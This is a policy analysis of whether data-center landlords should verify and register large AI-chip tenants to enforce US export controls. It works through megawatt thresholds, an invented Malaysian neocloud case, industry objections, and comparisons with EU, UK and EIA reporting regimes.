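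The same 10 MW can therefore take less than three months or more than 16. The landlord can find out which chips the tenant has, but not the number format or the utilization. Switching from H100s to GB200s gives a 10 MW hall about 1.7 times as much 16-bit computing, so BIS would have to lower the threshold for each chip generation to cover the same amount of computing.

A regulator also has to decide how long a training run could reasonably last. With GB200s at 40% utilization, finishing 10^26 calculations takes about 24 MW over 90 days, but less than 6 MW over a full year. If developers rarely train one model for more than three or four months, a 10 MW threshold covers many tenants that are too small to finish a run of that size in time. That threshold may still be sensible for a rule about smuggling, since a tenant can divert chips without training anything.

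Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that 10 MW was enough for a large training run. That fits their proposed starting point: outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 calculations, which a 10 MW hall of H100s could do in about 74 days at 40% utilization. Developers now train on much larger clusters, so 10 MW is a poor guide to who is building the most capable models.

A threshold based on power would also cover tenants with no AI chips. A bank that rents 12 MW for ordinary servers should be able to say so on a short form and skip the other requirements, although the landlord would check again if 130 kW racks arrived. Including rack density in the threshold would be less reliable, since a tenant could stay under it by spreading its AI servers over more racks.

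Egan and Heim expected most cloud customers to use either far less computing than the threshold or far more, so few would be close to it. Leases come in a much wider range of sizes, and a tenant could stay just under a 10 MW threshold by leasing 9.9 MW. A tenant could also divide its demand, for example by renting 2 MW from each of nine landlords, much as bank customers began splitting their deposits when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000.

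Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers share information to catch customers who stay under a threshold by splitting their compute across providers. They could possibly use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. Antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what is allowed. Landlords could avoid most of this problem by reporting to BIS instead of to one another. For example, each landlord could report the owner and contracted power of every AI tenant above 2 MW, and BIS could apply the full checks once a single owner's leases added up to 10 MW.

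The November rule sets its threshold in total processing performance, which also avoids counting calculations over time. A 10 MW hall of GB200s has a total processing performance of about 218 million, 18 times the threshold. But the threshold depends on who the remote users are, so it can't replace a megawatt threshold for deciding which tenants a landlord has to check.

### Passing the questions on to sub-tenants and remote users

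If a tenant sublets part of its hall to a company that brings its own servers, the landlord can check that company directly, because its staff need badges and its servers arrive through the loading dock. The lease should forbid any sub-tenant to move in before the landlord has finished the check. Even if a sub-tenant takes only 1 MW, that power should count toward its owner's total across all buildings.

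Remote users are different because only the tenant has their accounts. The landlord can require the tenant to check its customers and to put the same requirement in contracts with any customer that resells the computing power. In the earlier example of a neocloud that rents chips to a large cloud company, the neocloud would check the cloud company, and the cloud company would check the start-up that uses the chips.

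The 2024 proposal has a similar chain for cloud resellers. An American reseller would count as a provider and run its own checks. A foreign reseller would also need a customer identification program, and the American provider would have to give BIS a copy of it within ten days of a request. If the rule covered landlords, the neocloud would be in the reseller's position, and the landlord would hold a copy of the neocloud's program but not the customers' files.

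BIS has also placed this duty on the company that receives the chips. A January 2026 rule on exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires, as one condition of a license, that the "ultimate consignee" use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. In a leased hall, the ultimate consignee is normally the tenant. A duty to check remote users therefore fits the tenant better than the landlord, who would confirm that the tenant has accepted it.

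Someone still has to check whether the answers are true. The landlord can check whether the tenant has a written program and sends its certifications on time. An independent auditor can compare a sample of customer files with company registers and test whether the named customers pay the bills. BIS can inspect the auditor's work and compare a customer's name across several neoclouds. BIS's 2024 proposal would require providers to certify their programs every year and state how often they couldn't verify a foreign customer. BIS asked for comments on whether to require audits as well, but didn't propose requiring them.

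If any company in the chain accepts false documents, the neocloud may pass on a wrong certification in good faith. The landlord can't correct the error, and a rule shouldn't penalize the landlord for it unless the landlord had other evidence of it.

### An invented 12 MW tenant

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud applies for 12 MW in Malaysia, under a rule that requires landlords to run full checks on AI tenants from 10 MW upward. A company based in Texas owns 60% of the neocloud, and the neocloud's Singaporean founder owns the other 40%. One investor owns half of the Texas company and so indirectly owns 30% of the neocloud.

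The landlord collects the neocloud's registration papers, directors' names and source of payment. It lists the founder and the investor as beneficial owners, because each holds at least 25%, and records the Texas company as the ultimate parent. It checks these claims against company registers and asks for share certificates where the registers are incomplete. No person or company involved is on the Entity List, and the landlord finds no other reason to report the application.

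The neocloud says it will install 80 GB200 racks and rent the chips to about 40 companies, none with a parent in a D:5 country. The racks hold 5,760 chips and need 10.56 MW, which leaves 1.44 MW of the leased power spare. At 40% utilization, all the chips together could do 10^26 calculations in about 201 days. The landlord doesn't need this estimate to approve the lease, but it can give BIS the model and number of chips if asked.

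The neocloud has an American ultimate parent, so its supplier may be able to use the exemption from Malaysia's new license requirement. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says this exemption depends on monthly reports. The supplier asks the landlord to confirm the lease, its power and the hall's cooling. The landlord confirms these and leaves statements about ownership and remote users to the neocloud.

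Before handing over the hall, the landlord has the neocloud sign lease conditions that require it to check its own customers, accept an independent audit, and give 30 days' notice of a new owner or sub-tenant. The 80 racks then arrive as declared. At its peak, the hall draws 9.7 MW, enough for about 5,300 GB200s at full power. This estimate is 8% below the declared number of chips, well within the margin of error, so the landlord takes no action.

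Six months later, the neocloud wants to sublet 1 MW to a company that will bring its own servers. The landlord checks who owns that company and asks what it will install. The sublease is far below 10 MW, but the landlord still asks whether the same owners rent space elsewhere before reporting that it has no reason for concern. It can't verify a "no" without help from BIS or other landlords.

At the end of the first year, the auditor finds a customer whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The customer rents 200 GB200s, with a total processing performance of 8 million. This is below the export rule's threshold of 12 million, so the service may not need a license. However, the neocloud had certified that it had no such customers. The auditor tells the landlord that the certification was wrong but does not name the customer. The landlord requires a correction and a second audit in three months.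 If the customer expanded to more than 300 chips, about 5% of the hall, the neocloud would exceed the threshold without any change in the building's power draw.

In the second year, the Texas company agrees to sell its 60% stake to a holding company in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is a listed company in Shanghai. The neocloud gives the required notice, and the landlord repeats the ownership check. The founder still has 40%, and no individual behind the buyer has 25%, so a landlord that asked only about individual owners might see little reason for concern. By also asking about the ultimate parent, the landlord learns that the neocloud is about to become the kind of company that needs a license to receive advanced chips.

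The landlord reports the planned sale to BIS and stops accepting new chips. It doesn't know whether the sale itself would count as a transfer of the 5,760 chips already in the hall, so it asks BIS before the sale closes. In the meantime, it keeps the power on and uses its contract to stop anyone from removing the servers. BIS can require a license, ask for changes to the sale, or decide that the existing chips may stay.

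If the neocloud had hidden the sale, the landlord might have noticed new directors in the company register or rent arriving from a different bank account. But if the Shanghai company had bought the Texas company itself instead of the Texas company's stake in the neocloud, the neocloud's shareholders, directors and bank account could have stayed the same. The landlord might not have learned about the neocloud's new ultimate parent until the next annual check.

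## Is it reasonable to put this duty on landlords?

The landlord in the invented Malaysian case could carry out nearly every check that fell to it, but that doesn't settle whether a government should require it to. A duty to identify large AI tenants and register their leases seems reasonable, because the landlord already has most of the facts and the work costs little compared with the rent. A duty to watch tenants and report suspicions is much harder to justify. The main published objections come from the cloud industry, and several are weaker when the customer rents ten megawatts instead of one server.

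### The case for the duty

Landlords have a small number of large customers. In 2024 the Commerce Department assumed that each cloud provider would have to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. A wholesale landlord may sign only a few leases a year, each lasting several years, so its staff can read every application. One thorough check, updated annually, covers the whole lease.

Landlords spend heavily on fitting out a hall before they receive any rent, so they already check whether the tenant can pay. That is presumably why Google's promise to cover Fluidstack's leases was valuable to them. On the same application form, landlords could ask where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A credit check alone wouldn't be enough, because a tenant with a rich parent company in Shanghai would easily pass it.

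A tenant that needs 10 MW and is turned away has to find another hall with that much spare power and cooling, which can take months. A cloud customer can try another company the same afternoon. A landlord also can't escape a rule by moving, because its building stays under the same government. The landlord can refuse a tenant before any chips arrive, when the hall has none of the tenant's servers for a lender to claim or for anyone to relocate.

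In October 2026, the law firm WilmerHale advised data-center developers to set up know-your-customer and end-use checks for tenants as well as cloud customers. Making these checks a legal duty would hold every landlord to the same standard, so careful landlords would be less likely to lose tenants to competitors with weaker checks.

These arguments apply to wholesale leases and large colocation deals. A retail colocation company with hundreds of tenants renting one rack each has a customer list more like a cloud company's, and a rule with no size threshold would be hard to defend for that kind of business.

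### Do landlords know enough to judge a tenant?

The 2024 cloud proposal drew 522 submissions, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). In a long and hostile submission, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include data centers as well as cloud and web-hosting companies, told the Commerce Department that cloud providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and probably lack staff who could recognize a dangerous model. A landlord knows even less than a cloud provider about what its tenants are running.

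The best reply is to require landlords to report facts and leave the judgment to BIS. A landlord can report who signed the lease, who owns that company on paper, how much power it rents and when its servers arrived. BIS can compare this with export records that the landlord never sees. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted something similar for cloud companies, saying they should be able to rely on their customers' certifications about AI models.

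Current law limits how far a landlord can rely on a tenant's assurances. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) warns that US authorities are unlikely to accept a customer's certification if the surrounding facts suggest a high probability of diversion. A rule for landlords would therefore have to specify when they may rely on such assurances.

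Identity checks might also catch nobody. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded in 2023 that checking foreign cloud customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse. Hackers can use stolen identities, work through intermediaries or rent from uncooperative companies abroad. The software industry association SIIA (2024) and several other groups also doubted that the checks would do much for national security. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft asked the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements".

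The skeptics all had in mind customers who can rent a server for a few hours and disappear. A stolen identity is much less useful to a tenant that has to send technicians, take delivery of tonnes of equipment and pay rent for years. Such a tenant is more likely to use a front company, and here the skeptics have a point. Several investigations have not publicly established who owns Megaspeed. On a landlord's form, Megaspeed would probably have listed the same owners it names to everyone else, and it would have passed. If those names later proved false, prosecutors would at least have a signed statement.

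### Would a landlord act against its own tenant?

At an assumed rent of $150 per kilowatt a month, a 10 MW tenant pays $18 million a year, and a landlord that reports the tenant may lose all of that rent. Bridge found a new tenant for its space, but another landlord might not.

Banks also profit from the customers they check, and governments deal with that conflict of interest through inspections and fines. The same approach works best for landlords if the duty concerns facts that an inspector can verify. A landlord can easily persuade itself that a room full of unopened crates is innocent, but it would find it harder to register an 18 MW lease as 5 MW when its own invoices show the real figure.

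Employees could also report a tenant when the landlord is reluctant to. Legislation pending in June 2026 would create a reward program for export-control whistleblowers, according to Morgan Lewis. A technician who saw servers leave at night would then have a financial reason to report it, even if the company preferred to keep the tenant.

### Tenants' secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to hide how many chips they have and where. A competitor could infer an AI developer's plans from the size of its new leases. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says that providers rarely, if ever, ask who a customer's beneficial owners are, and that many companies consider that information commercially sensitive. It adds that resellers guard their customer lists closely and would suffer if they had to give them to a supplier. A neocloud could object to giving its landlord a customer list for the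 same reason.

A central list of AI sites would also be a security risk. WilmerHale notes that drone strikes hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want to know which halls hold the most chips.

A regulator can reduce these risks by collecting less. The landlord needs to know who owns the tenant and how much power it has contracted, but the tenant's customer list can stay with an independent auditor. BIS doesn't need floor plans or serial numbers in a register, since it can ask for them in an investigation. Even a list of owners, addresses and megawatts is sensitive, so the register would need tight security and a legal ban on publishing individual entries.

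### Fixed costs for small landlords

The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that a customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition responded with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. For a 10 MW tenant, even $4,500 is only 0.025% of a year's rent at the rate assumed above. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost, though a large lease usually takes months to arrange anyway.

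Setting up a customer identification program may cost far more than each check. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set one up. At the same assumed rent, a landlord with a single, full 5 MW building earns about $9 million a year, so $1 million would be about 11% of its annual rent. For a company with fifty such buildings, it would be about 0.2%.

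But most of that estimate is for rebuilding an automated sign-up page to check identity documents. A landlord with six large tenants needs a form, access to company registers and a few hours of a lawyer's time. A threshold of 2 MW per tenant would exempt many small colocation companies. Companies just above it could share a checking service, similar to the consortium of cloud providers that the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* explored as an alternative to identity checks by each company.

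### Could tenants build their own sites or go abroad?

A tenant can avoid its landlord's questions by building its own data center, as Megaspeed apparently planned to do in Johor. A rule limited to companies that lease space to others would give large tenants a reason to do this, and the tenants with the most chips are also the most able to afford it.

The remedy is to put the duty on whoever operates a large data center, including an owner that fills it with its own machines. That closes the legal gap but leaves no independent party reporting the chips, because the owner would register itself and report its own. Building a site also takes years, which is too long for a smuggler that needs a hall next month. It requires land, permits and a large grid connection as well, so officials would have plenty of warning.

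Moving abroad is quicker. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that business customers in particular would leave American providers rather than disclose their owners and keep those details up to date. The prediction is plausible, but the coalition gave no figures on customers who had left for this reason. SIIA and its partners also feared that identity checks would erode foreign customers' trust in American providers. In January 2025, NVIDIA and Oracle made a related argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, saying that tighter controls would push foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Both companies wanted to keep selling to those buyers. The comment period for the November 2026 rule is still open, so the industry may not have finished responding to it.

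A duty that applied only to landlords in the United States would do little against smuggling and might send some lawful tenants to Canada or Malaysia. American officials can't simply order a Malaysian landlord to fill in a form, but they could allow new chips to be shipped only to registered buildings, which would give foreign landlords a commercial reason to cooperate. That condition wouldn't affect chips already abroad, which their owners could move to unregistered buildings. Covering those chips would require governments such as Malaysia's to impose a duty of their own.

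### Would landlords turn away lawful tenants?

A landlord that fears a large fine can easily protect itself by refusing anyone who looks risky. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected cloud companies to be overcautious under the 2024 proposal, which had civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation and no clear standard for compliance. Banks have done this for years, closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking them costs more than they bring in.

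Export law could make landlords even more cautious. Morgan Lewis says that the "high probability" standard of knowledge is relatively untested in export enforcement and can affect operators and financiers as well as exporters. The pending legislation would double the time limit for bringing a case to ten years and raise the maximum civil penalty per violation from just under $375,000 to the greater of $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. If a court treated a five-year, 10 MW lease as the transaction, four times its value would be $360 million at the rent assumed above.

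A landlord might respond by rejecting every applicant with a Chinese director, or every new neocloud from Singapore. Most of these applicants would be lawful businesses, and refusing one because of a director's nationality could break discrimination law in some places.

The usual remedy for overcaution is a safe harbor, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition also requested for cloud companies. A landlord that collected the listed documents, filed on time and had no facts contradicting the tenant's answers would not be liable if the tenant had lied. Some landlords would then do the paperwork and nothing more. That is acceptable if the regulator wants the paperwork itself, but it defeats the purpose of a duty to look for suspicious behavior. Overcaution is therefore a much better argument against requiring suspicion reports than against requiring a register.

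### The EU's energy reports

The EU's mandatory energy reporting, which applies to data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment (about 270 GB200s), also covers landlords. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year on energy, water and waste heat, and to name the building's owner and operator.

The American proposal's definition of IaaS was unclear. According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, it might cover "certain data center operators", and BSA, a software trade association, asked the Commerce Department to clarify it. The EU regulation avoids this problem by defining a colocation operator directly, as someone who sells space, security, network access, power and cooling to customers who install and manage their own equipment. BIS could borrow that wording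 almost unchanged.

Colocation companies still couldn't supply all the required data. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology trade association, asked the Commission to clarify which data these companies would be able to disclose by 2026. Two of the required figures, server capacity and storage capacity, depend on equipment the tenants own. For the first two reporting periods, a landlord that couldn't collect enough of this data only had to estimate what share of its floor area its figures covered. A landlord may also gather data from its tenants through an anonymous internal system.

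Participation in the first year was incomplete. In Germany, 335 of an estimated 529 data centers reported, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). Among colocation sites, 99 of an estimated 203 reported. This breakdown is rough, because the table's three types of data center add up to 230 reports instead of 335. The estimated totals come from an industry directory, which may include sites too small to have to report.

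Some of the reports were also wrong. Across the EU, the average site reported 17 MW of installed computing equipment and the median site reported 1.3 MW. But the average site's computers used 15.5 million kilowatt-hours in a year, a steady load of only 1.8 MW. A few operators probably entered their capacity in the wrong unit. BIS should expect similar mistakes in the first years of a lease register, and would have to check large entries before acting on them.

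The comparison with the EU does not hold for tenants. The EU wants to know how efficiently a building uses energy, so it can keep tenants anonymous and publish only totals. Export officials would need tenants' identities and individual details. Tenants also have little reason to lie about their electricity use, while those of most interest to export officials would have good reason to lie.

### Letting agents in the United Kingdom

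British law provides a closer parallel for identity checks. In January 2020 the UK extended its money-laundering rules to letting agents, who find tenants for landlords, if they handle lets at €10,000 a month or more. These agents must register with the tax authority, verify the identities of both landlord and tenant, and report suspicions of money laundering. The rules cover commercial premises as well as homes.

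Since May 2025, letting agents have had a separate duty that applies whatever the rent. They must tell the UK's financial sanctions office if they know, or have reasonable cause to suspect, that someone they deal with is on the sanctions list or has broken sanctions. In practice, even an agent who lets small flats has to check names against the list.

The two thresholds make sense together because comparing a name with a list takes little enough effort to do for everyone, while tracing a company's owners is worth the effort only for large contracts. A rule for data-center landlords could likewise require an Entity List check for every tenant and an ownership check for the large ones. It shouldn't copy the amount, however. At $150 per kilowatt, €10,000 a month rents roughly 75 kW, enough for about seven H100 servers.

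The money-laundering rules apply to agents who act on someone else's instructions, so they don't cover a landlord that lets its own building without an agent. Data-center operators usually negotiate with large tenants themselves, so a rule copied from them would miss most of the leases that matter. Agents look for dirty money and listed names, which can show up in bank records and public lists, but a tenant's plan to move its chips to China may not show up in its bank records.

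It's also hard to tell how well the British rules work. The number of reports doesn't measure how often agents' worries were justified, and the sanctions duty is less than two years old.

### The American survey of cryptocurrency miners

In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. The survey covered 82 companies, according to E&E News' *Crypto industry sues EIA over analysis of energy use*. A trade association and the mining company Riot Platforms sued on February 22, complaining that the agency had skipped public comment and failed to protect confidential business data.

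A Texas judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day. On March 1, eight days after the dispute began, the government settled on terms that Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) describes as "very favorable" to the miners. EIA withdrew the survey (Fortune, 2024) and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received (American Public Power Association).

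EIA was more careful the next time, starting in March 2026 with voluntary pilot surveys of data centers in three regions. EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies operating data centers there. On November 27 it proposed an annual national survey of data centers with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, with public comments due by January 26, 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify whether responding will be mandatory.

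In its proposal, EIA expects 1,400 data centers to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the survey, at a cost of $1,158,268. That averages nearly nine hours and about $830 per data center.

A lease register would need its own legal basis, because BIS couldn't simply use EIA's survey answers. EIA promises to publish only totals under a law that protects statistical data, and the same law generally bars the government from using identifiable answers for enforcement. The promise makes respondents more likely to answer honestly, so breaking it would damage the survey.

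The miners' lawsuit is also an imperfect guide to what landlords could do. The miners objected mainly to the rushed procedure, and the case settled before any final ruling on whether the government could ask the questions. Export rules are largely exempt from normal public-comment requirements, which would make a similar challenge harder. But a new form would still need approval from the White House budget office, and landlords would be handing over information about other companies rather than themselves. A hurried register could easily end in court, so BIS would be wise to publish the questions and confidentiality rules first.

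### Three ways to write the duty

The lightest version of the duty requires landlords to keep identity records and show them to BIS on request. A stronger version adds a yearly filing for every large AI lease. The heaviest requires landlords to monitor their tenants continuously and report anything suspicious. The cost figures in the table come from the cloud, banking and energy-survey estimates above, because there are no estimates for landlords.

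| Design | Guide to cost | Likely yield | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity records kept for inspection | $39 to $4,500 per tenant check | Faster answers once BIS suspects someone | Nobody sees the records until then |
| Register of AI leases above 2 MW | The same checks, plus about $830 per filing | BIS can add up one owner's leases and compare them with chip sales | False owners and unregistered buildings |
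| Monitoring and suspicion reports | About $190,000 a year for each full-time analyst | Possible early warning from crates, idle racks and removals | Many false alarms, and lawful tenants refused |

The analyst's cost is based on 2,000 hours a year at EIA's rate of about $95 an hour. Banks spend far more. In the survey cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, 97% of them had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees on customer checks. A landlord has too few customers to need a staff that large, but one with several buildings and deliveries at all hours could need more than one analyst.

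Records alone would have done little in the Megaspeed case. Investigators could have learned sooner what the company told each landlord, but only after they began to suspect the company. A register covering Malaysia would have let officials compare Megaspeed's imports with its leased power without relying on the capacity the company disclosed, and they might have seen the gap between the two earlier.

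A register would also help chip suppliers. If a supplier could ask BIS whether a lease was registered and how much power it covered, false leases like those alleged in the New York case would be much less useful. BIS could answer without giving the supplier access to other tenants' entries.

American energy regulators are building something similar for the power grid, a registry of large loads. Utilities will have to report any customer that uses 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The registry will probably list the building's operator as the customer, not its tenants. The threshold is also too high to catch smuggling, since an 18 MW lease would appear only as part of a larger building. But BIS could use the registry to find large data centers whose landlords had filed nothing.

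The one advantage of active monitoring is that no other design would require a landlord to report sealed crates before anyone asked. Its weakness is that most tenants are innocent, so even a low error rate could produce mostly false reports. Suppose there are 1,000 large AI leases and ten of the tenants are diverting chips. If landlords report eight of the ten, along with 5% of the honest tenants, BIS receives about 58 reports, of which only eight are right. Landlords afraid of fines would report many more honest tenants. BIS already has too few staff, and each false report could delay an honest tenant's chips or frighten its lender.

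A register can provide part of that advantage if landlords also have to report a few specific events. These could include a registered hall drawing almost no power six months after the servers arrive, many more racks than the tenant declared, or the removal of more than a tenth of the servers in a month. The landlord would state what happened and attach the tenant's explanation, without having to decide whether the explanation was true. An honest tenant would know in advance exactly what its landlord had to report.
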